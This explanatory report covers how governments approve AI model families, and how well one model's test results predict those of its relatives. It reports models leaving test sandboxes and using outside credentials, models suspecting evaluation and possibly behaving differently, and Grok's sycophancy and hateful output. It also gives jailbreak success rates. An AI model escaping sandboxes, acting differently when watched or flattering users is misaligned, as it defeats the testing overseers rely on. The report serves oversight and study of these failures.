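# Government approval of AI model families: how it is supposed to work and what a pass can show

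## What it means to approve a family of AI models

Approving a family of AI models means making one decision about a group of related models after testing only one or a few of them. Governments increasingly test AI models before their own agencies use them, and sometimes before companies release them. But companies usually sell several related models that differ in size, age, settings and price, and they release replacements several times a year. Officials can test every model, or test a few and apply the results to the rest.

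The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other US federal agencies, has said that it applies test results to a whole product line. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in a summer 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. An evaluation set here is a collection of questions and tasks, with scoring rules and pass marks, that stays the same for every model. A pass mark is the score a model must reach or the failure rate it must stay under. Whitman's example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then ask its safety board for a view on the family.

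### What a family contains

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions closely match the training text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more selective material so that it follows instructions, declines dangerous requests or works better in a field such as medicine. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and its effects can spread beyond the intended field. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives the example of a medical fine-tune that changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the new answers are right as often as the old ones, a test that only counts right answers does not detect the change. The paper's experiments showed this kind of accuracy-neutral change in updates to two main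 models and in ten publicly available fine-tunes.

A model version is one fixed set of weights, usually with its own name and release date. Changing the weights creates a new version. Developers also derive models from existing ones by training them further, compressing them, or teaching another model to imitate their outputs. A model family is whatever group of versions a developer or regulator chooses to treat as one product line.

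The name Claude covers many AI models made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Models overview* calls Claude a family and lists four current tiers: Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning, Opus 5.5 for most work, Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper option, and Haiku 5.5 for simple tasks in bulk. The price for a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) ranges from $8 for Fable to as little as ten cents for Haiku. Anthropic also still sells older versions such as Opus 4.1. Its software labels versions by line, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both belong to "opus". An official who approved "the Claude family" could mean all of these models, one line, or one generation.

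Each version has an identifier, the name that a customer's software puts in its request. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier never change, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Some earlier models also have short aliases that point to the most recent dated version, so an alias is a poor way to specify a model in an approval. According to the same page, other parts of the system can change while the weights stay fixed, including the router that directs requests, the sampling logic that picks among likely next words, and the safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which use differently formatted identifiers.

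Two products can have the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop people from misusing a model's abilities. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When a Fable filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

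The next level after the product is the deployment, which is a model in use in one place with its instructions, tools, data, filters and users. If a tax office connects Sonnet to its guidance documents and a hospital uses the same version to summarise notes, those are two deployments.

### The case for approving families

New versions arrive faster than agencies can test them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that on 9 November. If all four Claude tiers moved at that pace, Anthropic would release nearly twenty versions a year, and agencies buy from several developers. Whitman told a conference audience in August 2025, "Every week you have a new model that is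 potentially outperforming another" (FedScoop, *GSA AI chief*, 2025).

Old versions also disappear. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models for bias in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route the tests used, and the fourth behaved differently. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but did not meet their own notice periods in either of the two cases Facchini could check. An approval that names a single version can therefore remain in force after that version is no longer available.

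Officials also complain of repeated work. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described separate agency pilots "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". He also said that security sign-offs take months and that trials are overtaken by new capabilities before they finish. His remedy was USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies can try models from several companies. The pace of release gives officials a reason to skip testing some versions, but duplication is more an argument for central testing than for approving families. A central laboratory that tested every version once and shared its results would end the duplication without anyone having to assume that one version resembles another.

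The best scientific support for judging models in groups comes from the same bias study. Facchini had language models act as venture investors, reading a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile and deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Across 248,400 queries in three rounds, founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 model runs. In the last round, which covered six models and six pitches, the effect appeared in 33 of 36 combinations, and one model accounted for all three exceptions. Successors showed the same bias as the models they replaced. Facchini concludes that auditors should examine classes of models instead of single ones, provided that every response comes with a record of the model version that produced it and that a change of model triggers a new audit.

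That class is wider than a product line, however, since the models came from five providers. Facchini suggests that models might share a bias because their training data is similar. An official who knows that nearly all language models favour elite graduates still does not know whether one company's models resemble each other more closely than they resemble competitors' models.

### Approval, certification and two decisions easily taken for them

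Approval is the broadest of the terms in use and covers any official decision that lets an agency buy or use a model, or lets a company release one. A certification is a narrower, formal statement that a defined product met defined requirements on stated evidence. An outsider can check a certificate against the product and evidence it names, whereas an approval may be only a safety board's decision to allow the model.

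A security authorisation concerns whether the computer service hosting a model protects government data well enough. In the United States the main programme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which complicates the vocabulary by now calling its decisions "certifications". FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* describes the certification of the AI company Perplexity's enterprise service, which is a finding about the security of that cloud service. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide from an AI evaluation research group, warns agencies not to read a security authorisation as evidence of accuracy, fairness or fitness for a use. A service that is already authorised can also add new models. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*,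 reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP authorisation, weeks after one of those models had played a part in an autonomous cyberattack.

A place on a purchasing list gives agencies a price and contract terms. GSA negotiates such deals under the name OneGov, and its deal for Grok let agencies buy a model that GSA kept off its own platform, USAi. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reported in September 2025 that GSA's safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that the agency's data office had decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The deal covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that the account of the testing does not mention. On security, the deal offered only an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions. Grok was absent from USAi at the time, and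 The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) found it still absent in early 2026, largely because of safety concerns.

### Whether any government certifies families

As of early December 2026, no government appears to certify model families under that name. GSA comes closest, because Whitman described a working process for approving them. But GSA has published no family certificate, no list of approved families and no rule for deciding which versions belong to one. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) assigns the safety team to review individual uses of AI and does not mention families. In March 2026, GSA announced that it would write shared evaluation guidelines with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a spokesman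 did not answer questions about current practice, the scoring rubric or publication at the time.

Other official schemes apply to individual models. Under a US executive order of June 2026, security agencies use a classified threshold to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary for developers. According to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*, Russia has drafted rules that would require a model to pass state testing to gain "sovereign" or "national" status. The rules are due to take effect in March 2027.

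### Four inferences behind a family approval

An official who approves a family uses the scores of one or two models on one set of tests to reach a judgement about every member, for as long as the approval lasts, in whatever setting agencies choose. This takes four separate inferences, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another.

The scores have to measure the property that officials care about, using a limited number of test items. Anthropic tested for sandbox escapes, where a sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, by running more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, or just over fifty. Any rate for ordinary work inferred from that figure is a guess. It could be lower, because ordinary tasks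 seldom require an escape. It could also be higher because of test recognition, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Help Net Security notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The tested model also has to resemble the untested models in its family. Anthropic put several models through the same sandbox scenarios. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of them and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, close to the figure for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 10%, tested Mythos 5.2 and approved the Claude family, the approval would have covered Mythos 5.1 at about twice the limit and Mythos 5 at nearly four times. On this test, recent models from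 different tiers were far more alike than successive versions of the same product. This is one test by one developer, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that a shared name is weak evidence of shared behaviour.

An approval also covers versions that do not exist yet and changes in how a provider runs the present ones. Facchini distinguishes two ways a result can become outdated. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but alters its delivery, for instance its filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Customers cannot see either change in the responses they receive. A year later, the one model still available under its 2025 identifier showed the elite-university premium at about four fifths of its original size. The successors of the others showed premiums of different sizes, and in one of them the premium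 affected whether to fund at all rather than how much. A finding that the models favoured elite graduates would still have held after a year, but a pass mark on the size of the gap might have given a different answer for each version. This is why an approval needs re-test triggers, the changes or dates after which officials must test again.

Finally, the test set-up has to resemble the deployment. Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts in July 2025 after someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's message, telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. Whitman said that GSA would therefore test Grok with no system prompt, an ordinary one and a deliberately bad one. A pass then covers more conditions, though not every set-up an agency might build. The Wall Street Journal later quoted a GSA report that found in Grok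 "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That finding matters much more to an agency running the model without filters than to one with strong filters of its own. TAIRC lists further layers between a tested model and a public servant: a reseller's moderation, an integrator's search and ranking tools, and the agency's own documents, prompts and access rules. Whitman has conceded that a shared platform suits general-purpose work and would not fit the "ton of really niche use cases" that agencies have.

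## What governments approve today

GSA's approval of model families is one of several official decisions that can apply to a chatbot used by a civil servant. The same product may also appear on a purchasing list, run on a cloud service with a security authorisation, and use a model that government scientists examined before its release. Different officials make these decisions using different evidence. Most of the decisions apply to something other than a family, such as a company, a service, a single model or a use.

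### Entry to GSA's platform

GSA opened USAi, its platform for trying out models, in August 2025. GSA officials told FedScoop (*GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*) that each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can try it. The first checks safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. The second scores how well it answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find out how easily it breaks. One of the officials called GSA a "curator of sorts" and said it was mainly interested in American-made models, so a foreign model with good scores might still not appear.

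A safety team that works only on USAi reviews the results. If GSA admits the model, agency staff can use it through a chatbot, and agency programmers can connect their own software to it. Administrators can see GSA's evaluation data and compare models on cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias. An agency that likes a model can buy it on the ordinary federal marketplace or keep using it through USAi. At the launch, a pass allowed agencies to experiment with a model, and decisions about serious use came later.

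GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026, and Ryan Palmer, the GSA architect who criticised duplicated pilots, has described a move from small pilots to "operational use". FedScoop reported his argument that USAi is worth paying for because GSA handles buying and testing, so agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". An agency that adopts USAi on that basis relies much more heavily on GSA's three evaluations than one that used a free trial to compare chatbots.

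GSA has published little about the tests. FedScoop found a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF-API in GSA's public code repository. The tool's guide covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation, and a paper about the tool mentions a trial at a large US government department. GSA did not answer when reporters asked whether it used any other red-teaming software or tested for a tendency to spread misinformation. Whitman said GSA also wanted to check whether models matched what their makers had advertised to agencies.

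The methods were still being developed well after the platform opened. The March 2026 agreement with NIST brought in NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main laboratory for testing AI models, to help develop them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work covers performance, security and functionality in the tasks that government staff do. It is also meant to produce tools for measuring a model after deployment.

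It is unclear whether approval on USAi applies to individual models or to whole families. The officials who described the three evaluations spoke of a model passing them, while Whitman spoke of approving families. Both descriptions could be accurate if GSA tests one or two models in a family and then admits the rest, in which case some models on USAi have never been through the three evaluations.

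GSA also has a separate process for approving its own staff's uses of AI. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes two bodies that run it. The EDGE Board, a group of senior executives, sets the agency's acceptable level of risk and approves high-impact uses. An AI Oversight Committee reviews every request to use AI. Before a high-impact system goes live, its owner must write an impact statement, test the system in realistic conditions and submit it to an independent evaluation. These systems include the face-matching software for Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. If a system later breaks the rules, the EDGE Board can order it shut down. Under this process, GSA can refuse a good model for a particular job, which it cannot do by deciding on a whole model family.

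### Listing for purchase

In 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing list, the Multiple Award Schedule, without specifying versions. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, said at the time that the agency was focusing on models that put truthfulness, accuracy and freedom from ideological bias first. The announcement included no test results.

The OneGov discount deals differ in what they cover. The deal with Meta that GSA (2025) announced covers Llama, Meta's whole line of openly available models. The xAI deal covers two specific versions and costs each agency 42 cents for 18 months. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging each agency a dollar a year. Prices this low do little to discourage a hasty purchase, so an agency's own assessment of the product becomes the main check.

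GSA has also sought the right to test products after it has bought them. A draft contract clause that FedScoop described in March 2026 would have let officials assess an AI system for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. It would also have required vendors to allow "any lawful Government purpose". GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation, a departure from the standard purchasing regulations. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. A right to test after purchase suits products that change after the sale, but only if officials use it.

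A purchasing decision can also cover a whole company, with no test involved. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in every lawful situation, and President Trump told the government to stop using the company's technology. GSA then removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. Its statement cited the president's directive and national security and did not mention any evaluation. The removal made every Claude model unavailable through these routes, regardless of its test scores. The exclusion was temporary, and by late October FedScoop had reported that GSA had expanded its OneGov agreement with Anthropic.

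An agency that builds a service on one company's models therefore faces a risk that no test of those models can measure. The exclusion also shows that "approved" can mean different things, since a model family can pass every evaluation and still be excluded for policy reasons, then return later without any change to the models.

### What GSA found about Grok 4

GSA's data office cleared xAI's Grok 4 in September 2025. GSA's AI team later reported serious safety failures in Grok, and the officials in charge of purchasing kept it on sale. This record is more mixed than the account in some reports, according to which GSA found Grok 4 to be below its standard.

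The first evaluation followed the antisemitic posts of July 2025. A GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team and data scientists from the agency's data office tried to reproduce the reported behaviour in Grok 3 and Grok 4. They also tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause of the failures. The data office gave its clearance based on these results, subject to the safety team's guidelines. The official added that GSA was "continuously monitoring" the model. GSA did not publish the guidelines or the scores.

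Whitman was both chief data officer and chief AI officer at the time, so the office that cleared Grok 4 reported to the official responsible for spreading AI through the agency. He had earlier said that the results would go to a safety board. The GSA official does not mention a board, but the results may have gone to one.

In early 2026, GSA staff who study AI sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The report warned about Grok without filters and found that its failures went beyond edge cases. Futurism's *Dark Horse*, summarizing the Journal's reporting, adds that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its users, and too easy to manipulate. The concerns reached Edward Forst, the head of GSA.

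While Grok was still not on USAi, officials were told to put xAI's logo on the platform's website. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had "followed established procedures" and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule", meaning the purchasing schedule.

The clearance and the report do not strictly contradict each other, because the data office cleared Grok 4 for use within guidelines and the staff report was most critical of Grok in unguarded set-ups. But GSA controls the set-up on USAi and could have added filters there. It still kept Grok off the platform, which suggests that some officials doubted filters would be enough.

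GSA does not appear to have ever announced that it had formally failed a model. In a statement quoted by FedScoop in August 2025, it said that a model's absence from USAi "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Agencies therefore could not tell from the platform whether a missing model had done badly or was still waiting for a test. On the purchasing side, agencies could buy Grok 4 for less than half a dollar.

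### Security authorisation at FedRAMP and the Pentagon

FedRAMP spares agencies from each having to assess the same cloud provider from scratch. Its assessments examine, for example, who can log in, how the provider protects stored data and how it responds to a breach. An agency can build on that work when it issues an authority to operate, which is its own decision to accept the remaining risk of running a system. Whitman's plan requires this authority for every AI system in production at GSA, and a new one when the agency adds AI features to an existing tool.

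GSA has used FedRAMP's faster route, known as 20x, to bring AI services into government sooner. USAi runs in an environment that FedRAMP has authorised. A model on USAi is therefore covered by two kinds of official decision, one about the hosting and one about the model's behaviour. The same model bought directly from a cloud company may be covered only by the hosting decision.

The Pentagon also relied on data security when it launched its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops within the week. The first product was Google's Gemini for Government. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that the Pentagon and Google announced that all tools on the platform would be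 certified for controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not secret, and the impact levels are the Pentagon's grades of cloud security. The tools count as approved for operational use on this basis.

Impact Level 5 certification means that a soldier can safely put a document into the tool, not that the summary it produces will be accurate. Google said that its product reduces invented answers by checking them against web searches, but that claim is not part of the security certification. The certification covers a product, Gemini for Government, and does not specify which version of Gemini runs inside it.

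The Pentagon had other evidence about Grok, including a classified review of several language models in November 2024 by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. People familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal that it found security concerns in Grok that other models, including Claude, did not have. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. Its objections included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace and too little red-teaming by xAI. More recent government testing found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts a model's training data.

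The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in early 2026 a spokesman said that Grok would arrive on GenAI.mil very soon. The two sides had also reportedly agreed on its use in classified systems. On 15 March the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary for a copy of that agreement. She also asked whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts" (Warren, 2026). Her need to ask suggests that the public record showed little about testing for one of the most sensitive uses of a model.

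According to the Journal's sources, some officials also found Grok's behaviour useful for war games because it was good at imitating an adversary. An official giving Grok a single pass or fail for the whole department would have had to ignore either this finding or the safety concerns, while approving it for named uses would have taken account of both.

### Tests before release

CAISI works on models that companies have not yet released, whereas the schemes described so far apply to products already on the market. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and began as the AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

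In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They replaced earlier agreements and remain voluntary. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the department's AI centre will test in classified environments and focus on national security. Its staff will study some models with their safeguards reduced or removed, to learn what the models can do. The centre also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. One question it examines, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, is whether hostile actors could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons.

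One test of a model without its safeguards can reasonably stand for several products when it measures dangerous abilities, as long as the products share the same weights. For example, testing the unfiltered model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would show roughly what a user could get from either product by defeating its filters. The test could not stand for the products' everyday behaviour, because it would show very little about how often ordinary users run into trouble with the filters on.

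CAISI does not grant approval. Its agreements set no pass mark, and a company can release a model whatever the tests find. The centre has sometimes published its conclusions, as when it judged the Chinese company DeepSeek's model weaker on accuracy, security and cost. More recently it has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned after three months in the post.

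One of its test suites is partly visible. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful ends. A question might concern a protein-making process that can yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. It put typical accuracy at about 50% and the best models' accuracy at about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often recognised that a question could be misused and answered it anyway. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

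These figures would be hard to turn into a pass mark. High accuracy is useful to chemists but could also help a novice make a weapon, so an official would have to decide whether a higher score should count for or against a model. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's work with governments, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said the questions must stay out of circulation, because models learn widely distributed tests.

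### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It creates an official label for some advanced models, but the label is not a mark of approval. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable models are at cyber operations, such as breaking into computer systems. The officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

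The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The director of the NSA makes the final determination in consultation with other officials. Because the sentence that gives the director this power follows one about setting the threshold, it is unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. A law-firm analysis in The National Law Review takes the sentence to mean that the director decides whether a given model qualifies. It also notes that NIST, which has traditionally handled AI standards, has only a consulting role, and that many questions will stay unanswered in public because the benchmarks are classified.

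The order also calls for a voluntary framework with developers, who could do three things under it:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- help to choose those partners, who would get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

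The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come before a public release. The government can use the time to look for dangers and prepare defences, but it gains no power to stop the release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can also decline to take part.

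Covered status means that a model is unusually capable at cyber operations, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers. It does not certify that the model is safe. It can even widen access to the model, because another part of the order directs officials to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

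The order applies to "an AI model" but does not define the term. It has no rule for deciding when two versions are the same model, or whether a smaller model trained to imitate a covered one is also covered. The order also refers to models under development, which makes this harder because developers keep changing the weights until release. An early test result may describe a version that nobody outside the company will ever use. The classified process may address these points, but outsiders cannot check.

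### Schemes outside the United States

A Russian AI law creates "sovereign" and "national" statuses for large foundation models. Parliament passed it on 8 July 2026, a day after its first reading, and President Putin signed it on 26 July. To gain either status, a developer must show that its model complies with Russian law and with the "traditional spiritual and moral values" listed in an earlier presidential decree.

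The government is still writing the detailed rules. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, relayed an account from the newspaper Vedomosti of how officials and companies expected the process to work:

1. The developer tests its own model using a method based on risk.
2. It applies with a description of the model's architecture, its filters and the company itself.
3. An accredited laboratory reviews the developer's findings and checks the model's answers against special benchmarks for legality and values. It also tests some of the model's defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads so as to get round its restrictions.
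4. The laboratory sends its conclusion to a government commission on digital technology.
5. The digital ministry decides on the status, while two security agencies, the FSB and FSTEC, separately check whether the model is safe for state systems.

Status gives a model access to state support, for example in government purchasing, and to data from state information systems, as well as priority in some industries. A model without it can still be sold, since the sources said there would be no compulsory check for the whole market. The plan covers several points that GSA has left vague, including who tests, who decides and what the developer must submit. But the tests had not yet been written in August, and a benchmark for moral values measures loyalty to a state doctrine as much as any quality of the software. It is also unclear from the account whether a new version of a model with status would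 need a new application.

Before launching a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company generally has to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the security requirements, including banks of test questions and pass marks. Of the schemes described here, China's comes closest to a fixed test suite that outsiders can read.

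The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, but does not require approval before a model goes on the market. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can enforce these duties once the model is on the market. An agency buying such a model can ask for the documents but has no official verdict to rely on.

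### The units compared

The table shows what each decision covers. Apart from USAi, the purchasing lists come closest to approving families, because some of their entries give only a brand name.

| Scheme | Who decides | What officials or laboratories check | What a favourable decision permits | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAi entry (US) | GSA, after review by its safety team | Safety, question answering, resistance to attack | Use on a shared government platform | A family according to Whitman, a model according to other officials |
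| Multiple Award Schedule and OneGov (US) | GSA's purchasing arm | Price and contract terms, with an internal review of some models | Purchase by agencies | Varies: a brand, a product line or named versions; officials can also remove a whole company |
| GSA's own AI uses (US) | EDGE Board and AI Oversight Committee | Impact, realistic testing, privacy and security | One use inside GSA | A use |
| FedRAMP (US) | FedRAMP, then each agency for its own systems | Security of the cloud service | Reuse of the security assessment by agencies | A cloud service |
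| GenAI.mil (US) | The Pentagon | Data security at Impact Level 5 | Operational use with sensitive unclassified data | A product or tool |
| CAISI agreements (US) | No approval decision | National security risks and capabilities, sometimes without safeguards | Nothing; the developer is free to release either way | A model, often unreleased |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Director of the NSA | Cyber capability, on a classified benchmark | Nothing; the label opens voluntary early access for the government | A model, including one under development |
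| "Sovereign" and "national" status (Russia) | Digital ministry, with separate security checks | Legality, official values, resistance to prompt injection | State support, state data and priority in some industries | A model |
| Filing for generative AI (China) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment | Launch to the public | A service |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models (EU) | No prior approval | Compliance with the duties, after release | Nothing; developers need no pass | A model |

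## Deciding which models belong to one family

Officials have to decide which models belong to a family before choosing what to test. If the family is too broad, the approval covers models that would have failed, and if it is too narrow, the laboratory repeats tests whose results it could have predicted. Ideally, one member's results predict those of the rest. Officials cannot confirm this without testing every member, so they need criteria that are easier to check, such as the models' name, weights, training, computing power or scores on ability tests.

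### Five possible boundaries

A shared brand name is the easiest boundary to apply, and GSA's purchasing list already uses it for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. But developers choose names for commercial reasons. The Claude name covers models that left Anthropic's test sandbox in as few as 3% and as many as 39% of scenarios. Grouping by brand also leaves out closely related models. If a contractor fine-tunes Llama and sells the result under its own brand, the new product keeps most of what Llama learned but isn't counted in the Llama family.

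Shared base weights are a firmer link. These are the weights a model has at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Defining a family this way would keep Fable and Mythos together, which suits a test of dangerous abilities, but it would also admit copies that somebody has deliberately made unsafe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined public descendants of two small models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They included coding assistants and versions that people had trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals. A smaller sibling that the developer pretrained separately would fall outside the family, even if it had the same safety training.

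An official might instead group models that learned from the same data by the same method. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how alike such models are. The researchers pretrained three models separately on each of 25 mixtures of training text, then ran the same safety training on each model two separate times, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get round refusals. The researchers then measured the correlation between the jailbreaks that worked on each pair of models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

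- Pairs with the same base weights had a correlation of 0.984.
- Pairs with the same data and method but separate pretraining runs had 0.811.
- Pairs with different data as well had 0.779.

Sharing the data therefore added very little. In 67% of pairs with shared weights, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates was the most effective on both models, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only data and method. Data mattered more for how often jailbreaks worked overall, explaining 49% of the variation between models. Shared data is therefore more useful to an official estimating a rough failure rate than to one deciding which attacks to block. The models in this experiment have only a billion weights, and the pairs with shared weights differed only in the order of their safety-training examples. An agency's fine-tuning changes much more, so 0.984 is close to a best case.

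Computing power appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that developers already estimate. Using it to define families would group similar models from rival companies and separate a company's large model from its small one. It also does not reflect safeguards, since a developer can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model.

Measured ability can also miss differences between models. Fable and Mythos would get nearly the same score on any test that their filters don't affect. Models with equal scores can also differ in which questions they get right, after compression as well as after fine-tuning. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which compression changed between 5% and 13.6% of a model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. Grouping models by ability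 would also exclude a small model that knows less than its larger sibling but behaves just as safely.

### Results across the sizes of one family

Companies often sell several sizes of a model under one name, so the most useful shortcut would be to test one size and approve the others. The evidence that this would work is mixed.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first in plain words and then inside published jailbreaks. An automated judge decided whether each answer fulfilled the request. The table gives the percentage that did for the three product lines with more than one member. Sizes are in billions of weights, which Google does not publish for Gemini.

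| Product line | Member | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.5 | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| | 7 | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| | 72 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (Meta) | 1 | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| | 3 | 10.6 | 53.8 |
| | 70 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Flash | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| | Pro | 1.8 | 9.4 |

If a regulator had set a limit of 15% with jailbreaks and tested only the largest Qwen2.5 model, the approval would also have covered the smallest one, which scored more than four times the limit. The largest Qwen and Llama models, which come from rival companies, were about five points apart, while scores varied by 58 points within the Qwen line and 48 within the Llama line. The two Gemini models differed by only four points, so some product lines are much more uniform than others.

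Size may not be the whole cause. Pal ran the small models as compressed copies on a single machine and reached the large ones through commercial hosts. No model was run both ways, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of the setup. The Llama line also mixes two generations. Earlier work with HarmBench, a widely used collection of attack tests, found no link between size and resistance to attacks within families of 7 to 70 billion weights.

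The weakest member of a family can be a mid-sized model. *JailBound* (2026) attacked models with full access to their weights, and in Google's Gemma 3 line the average success rate was 17.8% at 1 billion weights, 38.4% at 4 billion, 57.8% at 12 billion and 29.8% at 27 billion. An official who ran these attacks on only the smallest and largest Gemma models would have seen a highest rate of 29.8%, about half the rate for the 12-billion model.

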